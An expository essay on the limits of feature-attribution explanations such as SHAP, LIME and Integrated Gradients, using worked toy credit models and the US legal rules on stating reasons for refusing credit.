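# Whether feature-based explanations of model outputs can reveal the process that produced them

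## A credit decision and three models that agree about it

A feature-based explanation of an automated decision names the inputs that counted most towards it. For example, a bank that turns down a loan may name the applicant's income, and a hospital's software may highlight the part of an X-ray that drove a diagnosis. Such explanations are short, and readers don't need to know how the software works to understand them. People disagree about how much these explanations show. A reader learns something about the decision, but it is much less clear that they learn anything about the process that produced it.

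Lending is a convenient place to start because official wording for refusals exists. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, contains sample letters. In one, the lender can tick a box for an income that "is below our minimum requirement". In another, for lenders who use credit scoring, the lender explains that a system gave points to the items of information in the application, based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers, and that this applicant did not get enough points.

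An applicant who receives a letter of this kind with low income as the reason would naturally assume that the system received her income as an input and that the low figure reduced her score. Both beliefs can be false, even if the lender refuses everyone who earns as little as she does and accepts everyone who earns more than a certain amount.

### What a scoring model is

A model here is a procedure that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns a number called the score. The features include income, tax paid and number of late payments. The lender refuses applicants whose score falls below a fixed threshold. Developers seldom write the whole procedure by hand. They train the model with a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the known outcomes of past cases (who repaid and who did not). The finished model may combine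 its features in ways that its developers cannot follow.

This is why lenders turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these with explanations that come with a model designed to be explainable. The usual post-hoc explanation in lending is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one output. Methods differ in how they calculate that number. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that financial institutions commonly adopt two of them, SHAP and LIME, to offset the opacity of their models. The features at the top of the resulting list are the cited features, and a lender legally required to give reasons can draw them from there.

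### Models A, B and C

Imagine a country where everyone pays tax at exactly 40% of income, and a lender whose records hold two features for each applicant, income and tax, both in thousands. The lender refuses any score below 80. It could use any of three models:

- Model A multiplies income by 2.
- Model B multiplies tax by 5.
- Model C multiplies income by 0.4, and then multiplies the result by 5.

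The refused applicant has an income of 30 and paid 12 in tax. Model A calculates her score as 2 × 30 = 60, and Model B calculates it as 5 × 12 = 60. Model C calculates 12 from her income of 30, then 60 from the 12. All three scores are 20 points below the required 80. An applicant who earns 40 and pays 16 in tax scores 80 on every model, so each model refuses everyone who earns less than 40 and accepts everyone else. An auditor with the lender's complete records would find no one whom the models score differently.

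Models A and B are nonetheless different functions. A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs every possible input with an output, including inputs that never occur. Write *i* for income and *t* for tax. The gap between the two scores is then

2*i* − 5*t* = 5 × (0.4*i* − *t*).

The bracket is the difference between a 40% tax bill and the tax on record. It is zero for every actual applicant, so models A and B have the same outputs on the data. Their outputs differ for an invented applicant whose tax is not 40% of income. With an income of 30 and tax of 20, A still gives 60 and the lender refuses, while B gives 100 and the lender accepts. With an income of 50 and tax of 12, the decisions are reversed.

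Models A and C agree for a different reason. Five times 0.4 is 2, so C's score is always twice income, whatever is in the tax column. Apart from tiny rounding errors, the two models give any possible applicant the same score. They compute the same function and differ only in that C calculates an intermediate value before the score.

Model C does not work from tax, but someone who inspected its intermediate value might well conclude that it does. That value equals the tax bill of every actual applicant, including the refused applicant, for whom both are 12. For the invented applicant, who has an income of 30 and tax of 20, the intermediate value is still 12.

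Philosophers and logicians draw both distinctions with other examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares "the highest mountain on earth" with "the highest mountain in the Himalayas". Both descriptions refer to Everest, but they would refer to different mountains if a peak outside the Himalayas were higher. A and B are related in this way. The entry also compares *x* + 1 with (*x* + 2) − 1, which must give the same value for every *x*, although the second takes an extra step. This is how A and C are related.

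Models can also agree in a weaker sense, by making the same decisions with different scores. A model that computed 3 × income − 40 would, like model A, refuse everyone with an income below 40 and nobody else, but it would give the refused applicant 50 points instead of 60. A lender who compared only decisions could not tell it from model A, even though their scores differ on most inputs.

### Whether real models are like this

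A flat tax with no exceptions is contrived, but the problem it illustrates is less so, because real records are full of redundant features, which carry some or all of the same information. In *Supervising Feature Influence*, Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) describe a lender whose young applicants have low incomes and whose older applicants have high ones. One predictor uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses a weighted combination of the two, yet all three make nearly the same predictions about the people who actually apply. Ordinary training rewards low error on cases like those in the records, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer one predictor, though an applicant may have strong reasons to. As Sen and colleagues point out, a lender might justify using income even where this leads it to approve one age group more often than another, whereas using age directly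 may have no such defence. To find out which predictor they have, Sen and colleagues hold age fixed and vary income, which means making up applicants who are untypical of the population.

Collecting more real cases may not help. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a medical version of the problem, in which one model detects disease in X-rays from signs of the disease and another from how the patient was positioned. Positioning and disease go together in every population that anyone can test. If a new batch of patients preserves that link, the new records are as uninformative as the old, and if it breaks the link, the problem was never of this kind. One sick patient positioned like a healthy person would settle the matter, but somebody has to produce that case on purpose. Oh and Jin mainly ask whether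 explanations license claims about the disease, and they think not. Their argument applies equally to the more modest question of which input a model uses.

This also matters in practice for post-hoc explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make identical predictions and finds that their explanations attribute importance to different features in more than a third of cases.

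### Three things "process" can mean

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this as reflecting the model's true reasoning process, and separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper reports that the field has no standard answer to what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's logic, which leaves the same questions open. Models A, B and C suggest that "process" can mean at least three things.

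The process can mean the inputs the model uses. A model uses a feature if, for at least one possible case, changing that feature alone changes the output. If the applicant's income rises from 30 to 45 and her tax stays at 12, models A and C give 90 and model B still gives 60, so A and C use income and B does not. By this definition, a feature that cancels out of the arithmetic does not count, so a model that computed 2 × income + tax − tax would not be using tax. The test also requires an applicant with an income of 45 and tax of 12, a combination that will never occur among the lender's applicants.

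"Process" can also mean the rule that determines which output goes with each possible input. For A and C, the rule is that the score is twice income; for B, it is that the score is five times tax. Knowing which inputs a model uses is not enough to determine its rule. A model that multiplied income by 3 would use the same input as A, but it would give the refused applicant 90 points and approve her loan.

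Or it can mean the computation, the internal steps by which the model gets from input to output. Only here do A and C come apart. (Terminology varies: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "rule" for the steps themselves, so that *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1 count there as different rules.)

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a similar loan-risk system to distinguish rule from computation. Describing what the system does means giving the risk value for any combination of income, date of birth and home address, while describing how it does this requires finding the states in between. For instance, a trained system might sort applicants into its own categories, which roughly match character traits such as "foolhardy". It might put someone who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme in that category, even though a bank employee would see nothing wrong.

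Zednik recounts a study of neural networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), which can be worked out in more than one way. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives −1, then 6, then the answer, −1. Keeping a running total from left to right, and flipping signs where the brackets require it, gives 3, then 6, then −1. The networks' internal activity fitted the running total better, but their answers could not have shown this because both methods give the same result.

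None of these senses covers how the model came to be trained that way. As Zednik notes, that concerns the learning algorithm, not the program the trained model executes.

The three senses are nested. The computation fixes the rule, and the rule fixes which inputs the model uses, but nobody can infer in the other direction. An explanation can therefore be right about one and wrong about another, as three statements that a lender might make about its model show:

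| Statement about the model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses income (inputs used) | True | False | True |
| Its score is twice income for every possible input (rule) | True | False, though it holds for all actual applicants | True |
| It doubles the income figure in a single step (computation) | True | False | False |

The refusal letter, which cites low income, covers only the top row. It is right about model C's inputs but leaves out the rule and the steps. If the lender runs model B, the letter is wrong about the model, even though an applicant who checked it against every other applicant in the country would find that low earners are the people who don't get loans.

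Researchers do not always distinguish these cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that methods such as SHAP and LIME identify which inputs matter but not the computations linking inputs to outputs. It also warns that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute very differently, one using robust features and the other a brittle shortcut that fails when conditions change. But if only one model fails under new conditions, their behaviour was identical only on the cases tested. This is true of A and B, so a well-chosen input will expose the difference between them. A and C give the same output for every input, so only examining their steps can reveal how they differ.

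The same ambiguity affects an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many tests of faithfulness but do not themselves defend, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they share a reasoning process. If "the same predictions" means the same on the data, models A and B are a counterexample in every sense of "process". If it means the same on every possible input, A and B are no longer a counterexample, and whether A and C are one depends on the sense of "process", because the assumption is trivially true of the rule and false of the computation. Evaluators use the assumption to derive a test that counts a method as unfaithful if it interprets two models differently although they make the same decisions. On the lender's records, a method that cites income for model A and tax for model B would fail this test even though it is right about both.

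## How feature attributions are calculated

The main ways to calculate feature attributions are the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which are the basis of SHAP. All four are simple enough to work out by hand on a small model. Models A, B and C would hide most of the differences between them, because their scores rise in a straight line with the inputs. A model that multiplies its two features is more revealing:

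*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ × *x*₂.

For the input (3, 2), the output is 6. Some methods also need a reference input to compare this one with, and (0, 0) will do because its output is 0. It is hard to say how much of the 6 belongs to each feature, because setting either one to 0 makes the output 0.

### Slopes around the case

The gradient's entry for feature *i* is the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when *x*ᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In the example, adding a small amount *h* to *x*₁ adds 2*h* to the output, because *x*₂ is 2, and adding *h* to *x*₂ adds 3*h*. The gradient is therefore (2, 3), so *x*₂ ranks above *x*₁ even though *x*₁ is the larger number.

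The gradient for model A is (2, 0), meaning that the score rises by two points per thousand of income and does not change with tax. That is correct, but the gradient is the same for every applicant, so it can't explain why this applicant scored lower than others.

Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit. The same happens with a lender's yes-or-no decision. An applicant refused at an income of 30 would still be refused at 30.1, so the gradient of the decision is zero for income and every other feature, which is one reason to explain the score instead.

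LIME also produces slopes, but its user only needs to be able to run the model, not to differentiate it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. LIME makes up cases near the one in question, runs the model on each of them, and gives each a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs. This is a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

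*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The sum runs over the made-up cases *z*. The bracket is the surrogate's error on *z*, and πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) is the weight, where *D* is the distance between *z* and the original case *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out surrogates with more than a set number of features.

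Four made-up cases are enough for the product model: (4, 3), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 1). The model's outputs for them are 12, 4, 6 and 2. All four are equally far from (3, 2), so they get equal weight, and the best-fitting surrogate is

*g* = 6 + 2(*x*₁ − 3) + 3(*x*₂ − 2).

The fitted linear model is off by exactly 1 on each of the four outputs. Its coefficients are 2 and 3, the same as the gradient. On a more irregular function, the coefficients would depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chose.

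For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues instead create the nearby cases by deleting words or greying out patches. The equivalent here is to set features to 0, which gives (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), with outputs 6, 0, 0 and 0. An equally weighted fit now assigns 3 to each feature, plus a constant of −1.5. So LIME can rank *x*₂ first or rank the two features equally, depending on what its user counts as a nearby case.

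LIME can still reveal that a model is using the wrong inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples from the same collection. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, meaning one whose outputs match the model's near that case. Faithfulness in this sense concerns only a small part of the model's rule.

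### Dividing up a difference

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values start from a different problem. The output is 6 at the case and 0 at the reference point, and the task is to divide the difference between the features. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the output minus the reference output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′),

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, *x* is the case and *x*′ is the reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this matters most when people use the output as an amount, as when a model sets insurance premiums from customers' credit features. The gradient fails the test in the example, since 2 + 3 is 5. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value, another common method, gives 6 and 6, which is twice the amount available.

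Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs the gradient by measuring it all the way from the reference point to the case:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the case, along a straight line. The integral is the average slope for feature *i* on that line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change along it. In the example, the line passes through the points (3α, 2α), where the gradient is (2α, 3α). The average slopes are 1 and 1.5, so *x*₁ gets 3 × 1 = 3 and *x*₂ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral using 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

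Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the method starts with every feature absent, which in this example means set to its reference value. It then switches the features to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. If *x*₁ is switched first, the output stays at 0 (3 × 0), and switching *x*₂ then raises it to 6, so *x*₂ is credited with 6. In the other order *x*₁ is credited with 6, so each feature's average is 3.

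The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ *w*(*S*) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)), with *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

The sum covers every group *S* of features that excludes *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only that group is present. The weight *w*(*S*) is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, both weights are one half.

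Shapley values do not always split the output evenly between features. *SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on credit models, calculates them for 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 2), again with (0, 0) as the reference point. The Shapley values are 3 and 7. Each is the feature's contribution alone, 2 for *x*₁ and 6 for *x*₂, plus half of the 2 that the features produce only together.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give different attributions for some models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with (1, 3) as the input and (0, 0) as the reference point. Along the straight line between these points, *x*₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to it. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. In each order, the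 feature switched on second gets all the credit, so each feature's Shapley value is ½. Sundararajan and colleagues were proposing Integrated Gradients, but they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

### What each method measures

For the product model, the results are:

| Method | What the number measures | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change in the output when the feature moves slightly | 2 | 3 | 5 |
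| LIME, with cases scattered around (3, 2) | Slope of the straight-line model that best imitates *f* nearby | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Output gained through the feature on a straight path from the reference point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | Output gained when the feature switches to its actual value, averaged over orders | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every number in the table is a correct measurement of the same function. The first row is useful for choosing which feature to change slightly, and the last two are useful for dividing a total of 6 among the features. Calling all of these numbers "importance" causes confusion because they measure different things.

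In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare attributions, which summarize a function in a few numbers, to statistics such as the mean or median, which do the same for a large dataset. They argue that attribution methods can't all formalize one intuitive idea of importance, since their results differ so much, and that many of the methods have no clear interpretation at all. The first claim seems right, but the second seems too harsh on the gradient, which has a clear meaning, though a narrower one than most readers want.

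On linear models, much of the difference between methods disappears. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) studies methods that are complete, give zero to features that never affect the output, and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. For smooth models, any such method must return each feature's slope times its distance from the reference point, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the paper bounds the remainder by an amount that grows with the model's curvature, and for a linear model the remainder is zero. These methods must therefore agree on model A if they use the same reference point, but they can differ on the product model because it is curved.

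### The refused applicant and her reference point

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies Shapley values using a population instead of a single reference point. The starting value is the model's average output over that population, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output for a person when only the features in *S* are known. The software usually fills in each unknown feature with values from a sample of real records.

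Suppose the lender's applicants earn 50 and pay 20 in tax on average. Model A's average score is then 2 × 50 = 100. The refused applicant scored 60, so SHAP divides a difference of −40 between her income and her tax. If it reveals her income first, the expected score drops from 100 to 60, and revealing her tax changes nothing. If it reveals her tax first, the expected score stays at 100, because model A ignores tax and the software fills in her missing income from the whole population (a rival convention would infer it from her tax). Revealing her income then lowers the expected score by 40. In both orders, income gets −40 and tax gets 0. For linear models with missing values filled in from the whole population, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is to multiply the feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and its mean. For her income, this gives 2 × (30 − 50) = −40.

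Here SHAP has correctly picked out the input that model A uses, but the number it assigns depends on the people she is compared with. *SHAP in Practice* lists three choices that lenders make: the average applicant, the average approved applicant, or one particular applicant. If approved applicants earn 60 on average, her income gets −60. Compared with someone who earns 40 and only just passes, it gets −20, which is exactly her shortfall. Compared with someone who earns 20, it gets +20, so her low income counts in her favour. The chapter advises lenders to choose one reference, write it down and keep it, because a change alters every past attribution.

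A SHAP value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Model A uses only income, but for an applicant who earns exactly 50, income gets an attribution of 2 × (50 − 50) = 0, and tax also gets 0. Every feature gets zero because her income and score are both average.

Reference points that all have a neutral output can still give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects, though they add that a good reference point needs more than this. In the product model, (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2) all have an output of 0. With (0, 0), both features get 3. With (3, 0), *x*₁ never changes, so *x*₂ gets all 6, and with (0, 2), *x*₁ gets all 6 for the same reason. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same three splits, so the difference comes entirely from the reference point.

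The plain gradient has no reference point because it is calculated only at the case being explained. LIME instead requires a choice of neighbourhood and, when it works by deleting features, a choice of what to put in their place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five such choices: what a feature's absence means, the reference point, the path from it to the case, the distribution of made-up cases, and, for methods that pass credit backwards through a network, the quantity they conserve. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report these choices along with their results.

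Rounding a feature can change its attribution even when the predicted class stays the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then rounded their ages before giving them to the unchanged model. With ages sorted into three equally wide bands, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. For 94% of the 120, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by an unusually large amount compared with repeated runs on unrounded data. Patel shows that for SHAP this is equivalent to explaining the original model with the rounding applied to both the person and the reference records, which gives a reason for the attributions to change. The top three features usually stayed the same.

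### What SHAP's axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three properties, often called axioms. Local accuracy, a form of completeness, means that the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They prove that the Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties.

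Consistency is useful to a lender because, without it, a retrained model could rely more on income while the attribution for income went down. The theorem also shows what is wrong with LIME's usual weights, which Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic. In the deletion example, LIME's surrogate gave the actual case 3 + 3 − 1.5 = 4.5, though the model's output is 6. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose version, fits a surrogate similarly but puts infinite weight on the cases where every feature is present or every feature is absent. The surrogate must then match the model's outputs of 6 and 0 in those cases, so the constant is zero and the two attributions of 3 add up to 6.

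However, the proof that Shapley values are unique assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee state this condition, and *SHAP in Practice* notes that different reasonable definitions produce different Shapley values for the same model. Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. It is the only method that follows a single path from the reference point and always treats interchangeable features alike. Both theorems are correct, yet the two methods give different attributions for min(*x*₁, *x*₂). How strongly a uniqueness proof supports a method therefore depends on how well justified its requirements are.

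Completeness also doesn't show that the individual attributions are correct, since attributions of 100 and −94 would add up to 6 as well. Patel checked 3,240 SHAP explanations and found that the sums were off by at most about 2 parts in 10 million billion, but points out that they match by construction. An auditor who confirms that a lender's SHAP values add up has therefore checked only the software's arithmetic.

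The axioms also don't guarantee that the attributions identify the rule a model uses. Suppose one model outputs the product *x*₁*x*₂, and another outputs 6 if *x*₁ is at least 3 and *x*₂ is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. At (3, 2), with (0, 0) as the reference point, the two models give the same output for each of the four combinations of present and absent features, so the Shapley values are 3 and 3 for both. If *x*₁ rises to 4, the product model outputs 8 and the threshold model still outputs 6. The attributions correctly show which inputs both models use, but they don't distinguish the two rules. An impossibility theorem extends this limit to complete and linear methods in general.

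### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about how often explanation methods disagree. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagree. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed the prediction.

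The researchers turned those concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. In each comparison, the methods explained the same prediction by the same model. The data included news articles, photographs, and records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features each) and 1,000 German loan applicants (twenty each). The researchers ran the sampling-based methods until the results settled or with far more samples than usual, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of their findings.

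For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of an image, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Some of the agreement was automatic, because any two lists of the top five features out of seven must share at least three.

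On the defendants' records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The first two methods measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the feature's size or its distance from a reference point. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because the true explanation becomes harder to find. That may account for some of the disagreement, but the methods also rank the product model's features differently, even though that model is about as simple as a model can be and its attributions are exact.

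In 86% of responses, users who were shown pairs of conflicting explanations either resolved the conflict with a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

Newer measurements on credit data show a similar pattern. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) used the German loan applicants again and found that different versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, while LIME shared only six of them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a default-prediction model from 32,581 loan applications and ranked its 17 inputs by average importance under SHAP and LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, about two more than random lists would. Only one feature appeared in both top threes, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation among the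 eight shared features was 0.43, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few features.

Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so some of the gap may come from the different samples. Their model combines five smaller ones, and when they applied SHAP to each, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.78. The choice of explanation method still seems to have affected the ranking more than the choice among those five models did.

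They also report that income pushed the predicted risk in its more common direction for only 53% of applicants, which they describe as close to a coin flip. They attribute some of this to legitimate interactions between income and loan size, but the reference point could be a simpler explanation. In Model A, income has a negative SHAP value for everyone who earns less than the mean and a positive one for everyone who earns more. If the population were split evenly around the mean, the figure would be 50%, even though the model applies the same rule to everybody.

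Some disagreement, though, is plain error. On the census model, Patel ran each method repeatedly on the same people, changing only the random numbers. The feature rankings from two runs typically had a correlation of 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Patel also measured how well LIME's surrogates fitted the model's outputs on the made-up cases, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The surrogate for the product model would score 0.93 on its four cases. The median for the census model was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. At that level, the coefficients accurately describe a straight line that poorly approximates the model, even close to the person whose prediction it is supposed to explain.

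## What a lender's stated reasons must report

Explanation methods may disagree about which features mattered most, but a lender still has to send the refused applicant one letter. The law determines part of what that letter must get right. US law is strict about which factors a lender may name but demands little else.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal statute against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules under it. Both require lenders to give reasons for an "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account and refusing to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't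 just tell her that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so if it explains its points system, it must also name the factors that lost her points.

A lender that buys a credit score from a credit bureau must also disclose, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the key factors that lowered the score. These factors don't replace the lender's own reasons for its decision, so an applicant can receive two separate lists.

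### Right about the inputs, silent about the rule

The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scores, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor, for example the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

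The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It does not have to give a set number of reasons, though the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender's stated reasons must mainly report the "process" in the first of the three senses, the inputs the model uses. A lender running model A or model C can cite only income, without disclosing that the score is twice income or that an income of 40 would have been enough. A lender running model B has to cite tax, because its system does not score income.

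The difference between the two letters would matter to an applicant if her record contained an error. Suppose she earns 40 and paid 16 in tax, but a clerk types 12 in the tax column. Model B gives her 60 points and the lender refuses her. If the letter cites income, she will check the income on file and find nothing to dispute, whereas a letter that cites tax lets her find the error. Redundant features no longer carry the same information when one of them is recorded wrongly, and correcting wrong records is one of the purposes of the notice.

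The commentary goes beyond inputs in one respect, by requiring that the reasons come from the stage of the decision that the applicant failed. Lenders often combine a score with other checks. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, gives the example of a lender that approves scores of 700 or more, refuses those below 600, and may look further at the applications in between. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a fixed rule, such as one against bankruptcies, it must cite the factor in that rule.

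Suppose one lender turns away bankrupt applicants first and scores the rest, while another scores everyone first and then turns away any bankrupt applicants who passed. The two lenders make the same decision about every possible applicant. But a bankrupt applicant with a low score should get "bankruptcy" as her reason from the first lender and something like "income" from the second, and both letters would be correct. The reasons the law requires therefore depend on the order of the stages, but not on the arithmetic inside the scoring model.

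### Choosing the main reasons from a score

A scoring system may use dozens of factors, so the lender needs a way to identify the principal ones. The commentary does not require a particular method, but it describes two acceptable ones. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for that factor and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average is taken either over all applicants or over those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

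A lender might give points for income and credit history and require a total of 80. An applicant with 20 points for income and 35 for history would have 55.

| | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Average of those who barely pass | 30 | 50 | 80 |
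| Her shortfall against those who barely pass | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The applicant's main problem is income when she is compared with all applicants, but credit history when she is compared with those who barely pass, because they tend to have modest incomes too. The system scored both factors, so either is an accurate reason in the commentary's sense, and the lender may use either method of comparison.

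With only two factors, the choice of comparison group may make no difference, since the lender can list both. It matters when there are more factors than places in the letter, or when the applicant falls short on a factor against one group but not against the other. If she had 30 points for income, she would match the average of those who barely pass, and income would not be a reason under that method. Compared with all applicants, she would still be 15 points short on income, as much as on her history.

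These methods are closely related to SHAP. For a simple sum of points like this one, the usual version of SHAP would give her −25 and −15 compared with all applicants, and −10 and −15 compared with those who barely pass. The commentary lets the lender choose either comparison, even though the two can produce different main reasons.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of the two. A lender whose model adds up points could check this by running the methods side by side. The check is harder to interpret for a model that multiplies its features or combines them in a more complex way. Such a model doesn't assign points to each factor, so there are no average points for an applicant to fall below. The lender can use attributions in place of points, but then has nothing independent to compare them with. The commentary seems to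 have been written for scorecards, and it provides no test for this case.

### The CFPB's guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concerned lenders whose algorithms are so complex that they cannot accurately identify their reasons for refusing someone. The CFPB held that a lender may not use a model if it can't give specific and accurate reasons when using it, and that not understanding its own methods is no defence.

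In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations "approximate models", and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This was the closest the US regulator came to addressing whether an explanation method describes the model accurately. The footnote's description is too broad, because LIME approximates the model but an exact Shapley value does not. Requiring validation is reasonable for both, because a lender needs some evidence that the features at the top of its list led to the refusal.

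The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covered the letter's wording. The sample forms in Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were tempted to tick whichever came closest. The CFPB objected to this. For example, if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it predicts income. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops would probably need to tell her what kind of shop it was, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

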